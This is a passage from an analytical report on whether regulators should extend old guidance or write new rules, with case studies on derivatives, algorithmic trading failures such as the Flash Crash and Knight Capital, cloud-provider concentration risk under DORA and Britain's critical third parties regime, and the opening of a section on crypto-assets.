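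Supporters of extension can fairly say that the guidance was good but covered too few firms. The losses of 1994 and 1995 fit their prediction well. But some supervised firms also neglected basic advice. These included the banks that dealt with Long-Term Capital Management, as well as Citigroup, whose main bank the OCC supervised. Citigroup had promised to buy $25 billion of short-term debt tied to mortgage securities if nobody else wanted it, and had to do so when the market dried up in 2007. Its chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not previously known of the promise. In BC-277, the OCC had asked banks to report such risks to their senior managers and directors. The guidance therefore failed both by not covering AIG and by not ensuring that banks like Citigroup followed it.

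Law and politics best explain the sixteen years. GAO identified a gap that only Congress could close, a regulator who began to ask about it lost her authority to act, and a binding rule followed the 2008 crisis, the worst in decades. The case does not fit Coffee's cycle neatly, because in 1998 a crisis led Congress to restrain a regulator, probably because private firms paid for that year's rescue and the public hardly noticed. Britain offers a rough comparison. Lockwood notes that it made over-the-counter derivatives legally enforceable in 1986 and left much of their supervision to industry bodies, without the long American argument. Yet the European Union adopted its equivalent of Title VII only in 2012, also after the 2008 crisis.

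Whether an earlier rule would have prevented much harm is uncertain. The Cato Institute argues that derivatives played only a minor part in the crisis, apart from AIG, and many firms did lose money simply by owning mortgages. An earlier law might not even have saved AIG. By 2008 the company already had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it owned a savings bank. The agency's former director told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on its credit default swaps.

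## Algorithmic trading: what guidance for single firms could not see

Share trading is a harder test than derivatives for supporters of extending old guidance, because the SEC already supervised the exchanges and most of the firms involved. If the supporters are right, testing and trading limits at each firm should have prevented the worst disruptions.

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price and size of orders. A pension fund that offered a million shares at once would push the price down, so it may use a program that sells a few hundred at a time. High-frequency traders use much faster programs to trade for their own profit. They often resell within seconds, earn a tiny amount on each share and rarely hold much for long. By 2010 the fastest measured their delays in microseconds (millionths of a second).

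Many of them act as market makers, offering to buy and sell at the same time so that other investors can find someone to trade with. A market is liquid when investors can trade large amounts without moving the price much.

### The Automation Review Policy

On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth, and the exchanges' computers could not keep up. Orders sat in queues for long periods. In one system, new orders overwrote older ones once the file was full.

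Two years later, in *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (1989), the SEC asked exchanges to estimate how many orders their systems could handle, stress-test them and have outsiders review them every year. Compliance was voluntary, but the SEC warned in a footnote that it might propose a rule if too few exchanges cooperated, the kind of threat that Wu later defended. In the same footnote, the SEC told brokers to use the policy as a guideline and said it might issue a second statement for them. Its second statement, *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations (II)* (1991), again covered exchanges and similar bodies.

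The SEC wanted price movements to reflect changes in investors' views rather than computer failures, so the policy dealt with whether machines could process the orders they received. It did not address the possibility that every machine could work while the programs sending the orders reacted badly to one another.

By the time the SEC proposed replacing the policy with *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2013), a few mostly manual markets had become more than 50 competing venues, almost all fully electronic. The SEC's own rules had encouraged this by rewarding automation and speed. Its staff had extended the policy through letters. In 2001 they listed the system changes and breakdowns that exchanges should report, and in 2009 they reminded exchanges that their software had to follow the law. Inspectors also borrowed standards from other sources, including publications by the council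 of bank regulators that wrote the guidance on passwords.

In 1998 the SEC had made part of the policy binding on alternative trading systems, which match buyers and sellers but are not exchanges. The rule applied only to systems with at least 20% of the trading in a security. By 2013 no system was large enough for the rule to apply.

In 1991 GAO warned that neither the SEC nor the CFTC had the technical ability to control the risks of automation. In 2001 it found that the SEC's voluntary programme gave reasonable assurance that exchanges were dealing with capacity and security. In 2004 GAO recommended making the policy mandatory, because some participants had not acted on the SEC staff's advice. The SEC did not propose a rule for another eight and a half years.

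### The Flash Crash

The biggest disruption began with an ordinary sale on May 6, 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Buyers' standing offers for E-Minis had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

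The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed what followed almost second by second and published their findings on September 30 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints their summary.

The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 40,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 3,600. If traders then started passing the same contracts among themselves and the volume doubled to 80,000, the program would sell 7,200, although no new buyers had arrived. The program finished selling in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price.

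High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts, but they do not like to hold many, so they soon began to sell. From 2:41 to 2:44 the E-Mini fell about 3%. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold the equivalent shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. High-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the volume in that period, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy dropped below 1% of the morning's level.

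At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised and then rose, although the company's program kept selling until about 2:51. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter new orders.

The trouble in individual shares was just beginning. Market makers had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some resumed trading but offered worse prices, and many left the market.

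Market makers had a duty to quote prices continuously, which they could meet with "stub quotes", offers at prices they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious offers were gone, orders to trade at any available price reached these quotes, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), and ended the day down 348. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, but let sales at half price stand.

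The cause is still in dispute. The exchange objected that the company's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% while the program was running. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with entering large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on May 6. He pleaded guilty the next year. The joint staff report had not mentioned his orders, and it is unclear how much they contributed.

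### Why single-firm controls missed it

Each market maker that paused was following good practice, and an examiner would have approved of its automatic limit. The joint staff report observed that one firm's withdrawal might not matter much, but many withdrawing at once could cause a crisis. The exchanges could also have complied fully with the Automation Review Policy, since the staffs did not think data delays were the main cause. This is strong evidence against the prediction that controls at each firm would be enough.

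The market also depended on very few firms. According to *The Flash Crash*, only 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-Mini that day belonged to high-frequency traders. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* describes the concern that a shock to a few such firms could affect the whole market.

But officials had seen a similar crash in 1987. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that mechanical selling, regardless of price, had driven much of it. Many dealers had also stopped answering their telephones. Exchanges therefore adopted market-wide trading halts, but by 2010 these required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. did not count. In the 2010 crash, the Dow fell about 9%, at about 2:45 p.m., so trading was not halted. Regulators had understood the danger in 1988 but had designed the halts for a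 crash that lasted all day. They did not adjust the halts enough as trading became faster year by year, which fits Ford's argument about small changes.

### Trading pauses

The SEC acted before it had finished its investigation. On May 20 its chairman told Congress that the agency was working with exchanges to pause trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves (SEC 2010). On June 10 it approved binding exchange rules, on a trial basis, that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The exchanges also banned stub quotes that year. In 2013 they began replacing the pauses with the "limit up-limit down" system, which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge.

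The new system worked imperfectly on August 24, 2015, when prices fell sharply and it halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other securities, and traders found the funds hard to value when they could not see current prices for the basket. The market-wide halts, which regulators had reset to start at a 7% fall, worked better. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened normally each time.

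### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, because some brokers were letting customers send unchecked orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of it took effect on July 14, 2011. Brokers must now have controls that automatically block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset limits for each customer and for the firm itself. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

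Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012.

1. Knight's order router split customers' large orders into small ones. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter told this function to stop when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.
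2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code used the same switch, or "flag", that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked.
3. On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
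4. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending orders after it had already filled the customers' requests.
5. Staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which turned on Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and a short position of $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices. But the wider market kept working. Private investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with another trading firm the next year.

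In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

### Regulation SCI

Exchanges had technical failures too. In May 2012, software problems at the Nasdaq exchange disrupted Facebook's first day of trading. The Swiss bank UBS reported a loss of $356 million, and Nasdaq set up a $62 million programme to compensate its members. In August 2013, a failure in the system that distributes prices stopped trading in all Nasdaq-listed shares for more than three hours.

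Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, told an SEC meeting in October 2012 that "we cannot build an unsinkable ship and cannot build unfailable software". The SEC proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) five months later and adopted it in November 2014. In the final version, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), the SEC acknowledged that automation had transformed the markets "in the absence of a formal regulatory structure" for key participants' systems. Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems to test their systems, review them every year, correct failures and report them to the SEC.

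Most of this builds on the 1989 and 1991 policies, as supporters of extension would predict. The main changes are that the SEC can enforce the requirements and that affected firms must be told about failures. But the SEC took 25 years to carry out its 1989 threat, and the rule covered about 44 organisations, according to Mondaq. The SEC declined to extend it to brokers generally, although it had told them to use the earlier policy as a guideline.

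In March 2023 the SEC proposed to add the largest brokers, including those with at least 10% of the trading in listed shares. Knight would have been close to that line. The SEC withdrew the plan in June 2025, along with thirteen other proposals from the previous administration. The Market Access Rule is therefore still the main federal rule on brokers' order controls.

### Regulation AT and the European standards

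The CFTC, which oversees the futures market where the Flash Crash began, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in November 2015. It would have required firms to test their algorithms and limit their orders, and some firms that traded only for themselves to register for the first time. It would also have let officials inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Traders strongly objected because they regarded the code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 but never adopted it.

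In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, and that December it adopted three binding principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before they trade, and report significant disruptions. The CFTC expected that exchanges could largely meet these requirements with the controls they already had, and it placed no new duties on the firms that wrote the algorithms.

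Europe used guidance as a temporary measure. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, issued guidelines on automated trading that took effect in May 2012. By then the European Commission had already proposed the law that became MiFID II, which was adopted in 2014 and has applied since January 2018. Under its detailed standards, firms must test their algorithms, limit the size and price of orders, review their systems every year and be able to cancel all their orders at once. High-frequency traders need a licence, and trading venues must be able to halt trading.

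This is close to the path Cortez recommends, with guidance leading to binding law after a few years. Because the law was already on its way, the guidelines gave legislators no reason to relax. The CFTC had no such law to back up its proposal, so a new majority of commissioners could drop it. But nobody has shown that the European approach made markets safer, and Europe's rules did not prevent a large trading error at Citigroup in 2022.

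### The four dates

Algorithmic trading created three problems with different histories, so one set of dates would be misleading.

| Step | Crash spread across firms | Error inside a broker | Breakdown at an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance extended | November 1989: Automation Review Policy | November 1989: footnote to the policy tells brokers to use it as a guideline | November 1989: Automation Review Policy |
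| Risk recognised | September 2010: joint staff report | January 2010: SEC proposes the Market Access Rule | September 2004: GAO recommends making the policy mandatory |
| First large loss | May 2010: Flash Crash | August 2012: Knight | May 2012: Facebook's first day of trading |
| Binding rule adopted | June 2010: pauses in single stocks | November 2010: Market Access Rule | November 2014: Regulation SCI |

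The recognition lags are about 21, 20 and 15 years. These figures are probably too long, which weakens their support for the critics, because in 1989 people still handled most trades and the danger had not yet developed. In January 2010 the SEC also asked the public whether firms with similar strategies could all get into trouble at once. If the Brady report counts as recognition of the crash risk, the lag for that risk is negative. The critics' better argument is that the guidance directed attention to whether machines could handle the volume, and few officials checked whether the halts designed in 1988 still suited a much faster market.

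The response lags vary even more. After the crash, the rule came almost four months before the joint report, because a frightening loss had made the need obvious. For errors at brokers, the lag was ten months, and the rule came before the loss, which does not fit the theory that regulators need a crisis before they act. For exchanges, the lag was ten years. Congress did not cause that delay, since the SEC eventually used powers it had held since 1975 or earlier. The SEC had a voluntary programme it considered successful, and it wrote a rule after a series of embarrassing failures.

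### Whether Knight weakens the case for rules

Knight broke a rule that had been in force for more than a year, which suggests that new rules alone do not make markets safe. Its compliance staff had listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of an unnoticed drafting error, the chief executive's certificate did not state that the controls complied with the rule. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault without reviewing its other systems.

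But the rule required the right thing. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, though Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight built up its $6.65 billion of unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped the router in under 90 seconds.

The Knight case is therefore good evidence that adopting a rule is not enough, but it gives little reason to think guidance would have done as well. A compliance department that misread a binding rule would probably not have been more careful with a voluntary one. Heavier fines might not have helped much either, because Knight already stood to lose far more from a software error than the SEC was likely to fine it, and it still did not have a second technician check the servers. An examiner who tested the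 router before August 2012 could have insisted on a repair, but the SEC brought its case only after the loss.

It is hard to count the errors that such rules prevent, because a blocked order never reaches the market. An error at Citigroup is a rare case in which the blocked amount is known. On May 2, 2022, a trader in its London office meant to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Britain had kept the MiFID II standards after leaving the European Union, so Citigroup had to have controls against erroneous orders. Those controls blocked $255 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm set to sell it over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in several European countries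 briefly fell. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 and found that it had no control that would have rejected the whole order.

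## Cloud computing: the United States extended guidance, Europe and Britain wrote new law

Knight Capital ran its faulty router on servers it managed itself. Many financial firms now use cloud computing, renting computing power and storage in a provider's data centres and accessing them over the internet. The three largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are all American, and they sell much the same services to banks in New York, Frankfurt and London.

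Supervisors in the United States, the European Union and Britain all began by extending their outsourcing guidance to cloud computing. The European Union and Britain then passed laws that let regulators oversee the largest providers directly, and the United States did not. This difference is the nearest thing in finance to a controlled experiment, but the two groups are not fully separate. According to the U.S. Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, when one country requires a feature, providers often add it to their services elsewhere. European law could therefore make American banks safer too, which would hide part of its effect in a comparison.

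### Why the outsourcing guidance fitted

Banks hired outside firms to process cheques and keep accounts long before the internet, and supervisors settled on the principle that a bank remains responsible for work it outsources. If a data processor loses a bank's records, the supervisor holds the bank to account. The bank therefore has to check a vendor before signing, write the vendor's duties into the contract, monitor its work and plan how to end the arrangement.

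All of this applies to a cloud provider. The FFIEC, the council of regulators that had written the guidance on passwords, called cloud computing "another form of outsourcing with the same basic risk characteristics" in *Outsourced Cloud Computing* (2012). It advised banks to ask whether their data would share servers with other customers' data, and whether the provider could delete everything when the contract ended. Mondaq noted that banks had previously needed to "interpolate" from general guidance on outsourcing, and that the new statement might tell them little new.

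The FFIEC took the same approach in April 2020. Its *Joint Statement* said it added no new regulatory expectations, and it focused on how a bank and its provider divide the work. A bank that rents bare servers must secure its own operating systems and applications, while the provider looks after the building, power and hardware. A bank that rents finished software mainly has to control who can log in and how the product is configured. The bank keeps overall responsibility in both cases.

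In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC replaced their separate documents on outside vendors with joint guidance. It covers vendors of every kind and each stage of a bank's relationship with a single vendor, from planning and contract to monitoring and termination.

US regulators also have some direct power over vendors, which most foreign regulators lacked. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, the three bank agencies can examine certain services, such as bookkeeping and data processing, as if the bank performed them on its own premises. Since May 2022 they have required these vendors to tell client banks about serious disruptions that last four hours or more. But the Act does not cover the rest of a provider's business, or services to firms that are not banks. Congress gave the credit union regulator a similar power because of the year 2000 computer problem, but let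 it expire in 2001.

### Ten banks and one provider

This guidance is poorly suited to concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Suppose ten banks each handle a tenth of a country's payments, and each runs its own data centre, which breaks down on one random day a year. On such a day, one bank's customers cannot make payments and the other nine banks carry on. Three or more banks would be down on the same day only about once in 1,100 years.

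A cloud provider then offers a service that fails on only one day in four years. A bank that moves there cuts its outages by three-quarters, so its examiner has good reason to approve. Once all ten banks have moved, their total outage days fall from ten a year to two and a half. But the banks now all fail on the same day, so once every four years nobody in the country can make a payment.

The country is worse off only if a day with no banks does more than forty times as much harm as a day without one of them (10 ÷ 0.25 = 40). It might well do, since shops could not take cards, employers could not pay wages, and people with a second account could not use that either, but the answer is not obvious. Each bank has made a good decision and its examiner has approved it, but the outsourcing guidance does not require anyone to work out whether the country is worse off.

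A single bank also has little reason to fix the problem, because it would bear the whole cost of a standby system at a second provider while much of the benefit would go to the rest of the economy. It could choose a less popular provider instead, but it may not know where the other nine run their systems. Under the 2026 limits, a US examiner would also struggle to use an MRA to press the bank to act.

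### What the US Treasury found

Supervisors had known about this risk for years. In 2005 the Joint Forum, a group of international standard-setters for banking, securities and insurance, advised regulators to watch for outsourced work concentrated in a few suppliers. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board examined cloud computing and saw no immediate risk to financial stability.

The U.S. Treasury concluded in its own February 2023 study that a failure at one of the three big providers could affect many financial firms at once, but it could not estimate how badly. Firms had no common way of deciding which uses of the cloud were critical, so regulators could not combine the firms' answers. Each agency could question only the firms it supervised, and none could see the whole sector.

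The study also suggests that keeping a standby at a second provider would be difficult. No firm told the Treasury that it could run its core operations on several public clouds at the same time. Most firms had plans for leaving a provider, but carrying them out would take months or years. Some firms thought that using several providers would add more risk than it removed, because staff would have to master several unfamiliar systems.

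Size also has advantages. A large provider can quickly fix a newly discovered security flaw for all its customers, and it can spend more on security than a small bank can. The Treasury concluded that large providers were not necessarily a problem in themselves, and the ten-bank example partly supports that conclusion.

The study contains one good piece of evidence in favour of guidance. Some US firms believed it was harder for them than for European firms to obtain the right to audit a cloud provider, and they attributed this to guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, that told banks to insist on audit rights. Providers find it harder to refuse a request when a regulator has told all its banks to make it. Specific guidance can therefore influence companies that a regulator doesn't supervise, though Europe's guidance was firmer than America's.

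The Treasury proposed cooperation between agencies, common definitions and more joint exercises with providers. In May 2023 it announced a steering group of regulators and companies to work on these (*U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group*). In 2024 the group published a glossary of cloud terms and other voluntary materials. These may help regulators measure concentration, but they give no agency authority over it.

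### Capital One

In 2019 a former AWS employee exploited a badly configured firewall to reach data that the bank Capital One kept on AWS. She copied information about roughly 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards. Capital One had set up the firewall itself, so the failure was in the bank's share of the security work, not in AWS's.

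In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million. It found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving much of its technology to the cloud, and had been slow to correct the weaknesses. The bank's board had also failed to act effectively on some concerns that its internal auditors had raised, much as Barings had ignored its auditors.

This is a clear success for extension, at least as a way to punish failures. The OCC did not need a cloud rule because its information security standards already covered the failure. But those standards are an unusually strong kind of guidance. A 1999 law required the agencies to set them, and although the agencies call them "guidelines", they published them in the Code of Federal Regulations and can enforce them. The OCC would have had a harder case if it had relied only on the FFIEC's 2012 statement.

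### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 20, 2025, AWS had a fault at its data centres in Northern Virginia. Computers find an online service by looking up its address, and AWS used automated programs to keep the address records of its database service up to date. Two of these programs worked on the same record at the same time and left it blank. Other AWS services that relied on the database also failed, and AWS took about fifteen hours to restore everything.

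The fault disrupted the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. No bank came close to failing, and the harm was small compared with the Flash Crash. But these firms were all disrupted because they had bought services from the same company, or from vendors who had, and not because they had made the same mistake or traded with one another.

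A bank could have followed the FFIEC's advice carefully and still gone offline. The council had told banks to review options such as keeping a copy of their systems in another region, which could have reduced the danger. But some of AWS's worldwide functions depended on Virginia, so a second region was not always enough. Two years earlier, the U.S. Treasury had described a similar weakness at Microsoft, where almost all cloud services depended on the company's sign-in system. A faulty update to that system caused a nearly global outage in March 2021.

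### Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022, and it has applied since January 17, 2025. Much of it requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risk, test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Most of these duties resemble those in the older guidance, but they are now binding.

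European authorities can now designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly, even if it has never held a financial licence. They use the registers to find out who depends on whom, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The registers are close to the central record that GAO wanted for derivatives dealers in 1994, and to the data that the US Treasury lacked in 2023.

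On November 18, 2025, the authorities named 19 companies in their first list, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). Supervisors can demand reports and carry out inspections, but there were about 30 of them when oversight began in 2026 (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*), which is few for 19 companies of this size.

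The overseers also cannot order a provider to fix a weakness. They can fine it for withholding information or refusing an inspection, but when they find a weakness they can only recommend a remedy, which the provider can decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the provider, but that threat is hard to believe when a bank would need months or years to leave. The EU passed a law to get beyond guidance, yet the overseers' recommendations are quite similar to guidance, though they go to different companies and are backed by legal rights to information.

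Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control European regulators would gain over American cloud companies. The list also omits some important suppliers, including Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of web traffic. On the day the list appeared, a fault at Cloudflare made many websites unreachable. Morgan Lewis (2025) pointed out that such outages show how much firms depend on suppliers further down the chain. Overseers might reach some of these suppliers by checking how the listed companies manage their subcontractors.

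The authorities update the list every year and may add AI companies to it. In December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under DORA because many firms may come to rely on the same AI model (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

### Britain's critical third parties regime

Parliament gave regulators power over "critical third parties" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their final rules in November 2024, and the rules took effect on January 1, 2025. But they applied to no company, because the UK Treasury had yet to name one, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. The Treasury still had not named one when AWS had an outage that October.

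In January 2026 a parliamentary committee pressed the government to use its powers. The first four designations took effect on July 13, covering the local subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The UK Treasury had found that more than 65% of British organisations relied on these four for their infrastructure (Stanciuc 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These firms sell financial software, data or payment services, so the regime already covers much more than cloud computing.

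British regulators have more power over these companies than their European counterparts do, because they can make rules for them and enforce those rules. The regime starts from six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons compares to the high-level principles for ordinary financial firms. The regulators' authority covers only the important services that a company sells to the financial sector. They have also agreed to share information with their EU counterparts. In late 2026 they were still asking how to recover the cost of this oversight, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives January 19, 2027 as the deadline for replies.

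Neither new law replaced the guidance. UK regulators told banks they were still responsible for checking their own suppliers, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The European Banking Authority published new guidelines on suppliers of non-technology services in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

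### Whether the new laws have changed any outcome

So far the laws have mainly changed what regulators know. EU officials can see which suppliers firms share and how often those suppliers cause failures. The first annual report under the Act found that third parties cause a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026). US regulators have no comparable count for the whole financial sector.

There is little sign yet that firms depend less on the big providers. European clearing houses were still under pressure in February 2026 to spread their business among more cloud companies (Alexander 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). The laws are meant to make each provider more reliable, and do not limit how many banks may use it. In the ten-bank example, greater reliability might mean a shared failure every eight years instead of every four. Designation could even increase concentration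 if banks treat it as a mark of quality. The British regulators have said that designation is not the same as authorisation, but the staff who choose a bank's suppliers may not notice the difference.

The October 2025 outage is not a fair test of either law, because neither the EU nor Britain had designated a provider by then. A better test would be a later failure at a company that both regimes oversee. If European banks recovered faster than American banks using the same service, the law probably helped. If all of them recovered faster than in 2025, the cause could be European supervision, improvements the company would have made anyway, or both. Years could pass without such a failure, which would not prove much either.

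### The four dates

The relevant risk here is many firms failing together, so Capital One does not count as the first loss.

| Step | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance extended | July 2012: FFIEC statement | December 2017: European Banking Authority's recommendations on cloud outsourcing | July 2016: FCA's cloud guidance |
| Risk recognised | February 2023: Treasury study | April 2019: supervisory authorities call for oversight of critical providers | July 2021: Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee calls for new measures |
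| First large loss | October 2025: AWS outage | October 2025: AWS outage | October 2025: AWS outage |
| Binding rule adopted | None | December 2022: DORA | June 2023: statute; November 2024: regulators' rules |

The recognition lags are ten years and seven months in the United States, sixteen months in the EU and five years in Britain. The American lag makes extension look much worse, partly because US regulators started early. They published their statement when few banks used the cloud for anything important, four or five years before Europe's supervisors wrote theirs. The calendar dates of recognition are a fairer comparison, and they are only about four years apart. The American date is also debatable. In August 2019, after the Capital One breach, two members of Congress asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of senior regulators, to consider treating the big cloud providers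 as systemically important. If their letter counts as recognition, the United States was only a few months behind Europe. If the Joint Forum's general warning of 2005 counts, all three lags are negative.

The EU took three years and eight months to get from recognizing the problem to a binding rule. Britain took about two years to pass its statute and another seventeen months to finish the rules. The American response lag is three years and ten months and still growing.

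Critics of extending old guidance predicted that it would hide the new risk, and the American case partly fits. In 2012 the FFIEC classified cloud computing as ordinary outsourcing and did not mention concentration across banks. But Europe and Britain also extended their outsourcing guidance, and their officials saw the gap fairly soon afterwards, so guidance alone cannot explain the American delay. A plausible explanation is that the providers were foreign to European regulators, who had little power over them and worried about depending on them. US regulators had partial power under the 1962 Act, which may have made the gap look smaller than it was.

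Supporters of extending old guidance predicted that the United States would have no more trouble than Europe. So far they have been right, though neither the EU nor Britain had a provider to oversee under its new law until late 2025. Their prediction that new law would add little has proved wrong. The new laws gave the EU and Britain authority over companies that their guidance had reached only through banks' contracts, and the EU's registers supply data that the US Treasury had said it needed.

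The EU and Britain legislated before any large shared failure, which counts against the theory that regulators act only after a crisis. The theory fits Britain's use of its law better. The British rules had been in force for more than nine months without applying to anyone when AWS failed, and the government named the first companies subject to them almost nine months later. The failure probably helped to bring the rules into use.

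## Crypto-assets: when the old categories are disputed

Supervisors in the United States, the European Union and Britain all treated cloud computing as a form of outsourcing. US agencies never reached similar agreement on how to classify crypto-assets. Between 2013 and 2017, four of them each applied its own category, and the same coin could fall into several at once.

A crypto-asset, or token, is an entry on a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The holder transfers it by signing with a private key, as with the digital signatures that Utah tried to promote. Some tokens, such as Bitcoin, have no issuer, while companies sell others to raise money. A stablecoin is a token meant to stay at a fixed price, usually one dollar, and most issuers back theirs with bank deposits or Treasury bills. Custody means looking after someone else's keys. Whoever has a key can move the tokens, so customers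 who leave tokens with an exchange depend on its honesty and security.

### Money, property, commodity or security

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the laws against money laundering, acted first. FinCEN (2013) told virtual currency exchanges that they were money transmitters, because its rules already covered anyone who accepted and sent "value that substitutes for currency". The exchanges had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions, but people who only bought goods with virtual currency did not.

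FinCEN warned in a footnote that it was interpreting only its own laws. Its job was to catch money launderers, and checking that exchanges still had their customers' coins was not part of it. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was for a time the world's largest, registered with FinCEN in June 2013. Eight months later it went bankrupt and announced that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing, though it later found 200,000 of them.

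The IRS (2014) agreed with FinCEN that virtual currency sometimes works like real money and is not legal tender, but it classified virtual currency as property for tax purposes. Someone who bought a bitcoin for $200 and later spent it on a $500 laptop had to report a $300 gain. Katten's *IRS Issues Pronouncement on Virtual Currencies* pointed out that federal agencies need not classify an asset in the same way, so the difference was not improper.

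The CFTC (2015) chose a third category when it found for the first time that Bitcoin was a commodity and ordered Coinflip to stop running a website for trading Bitcoin options. The law firm Goodwin (2015) noted that the CFTC offered no analysis for this finding. The finding gave the CFTC full authority over Bitcoin futures and options. But the CFTC can pursue only fraud and manipulation in ordinary commodity sales, so an exchange that sold coins for cash did not have to register with it.

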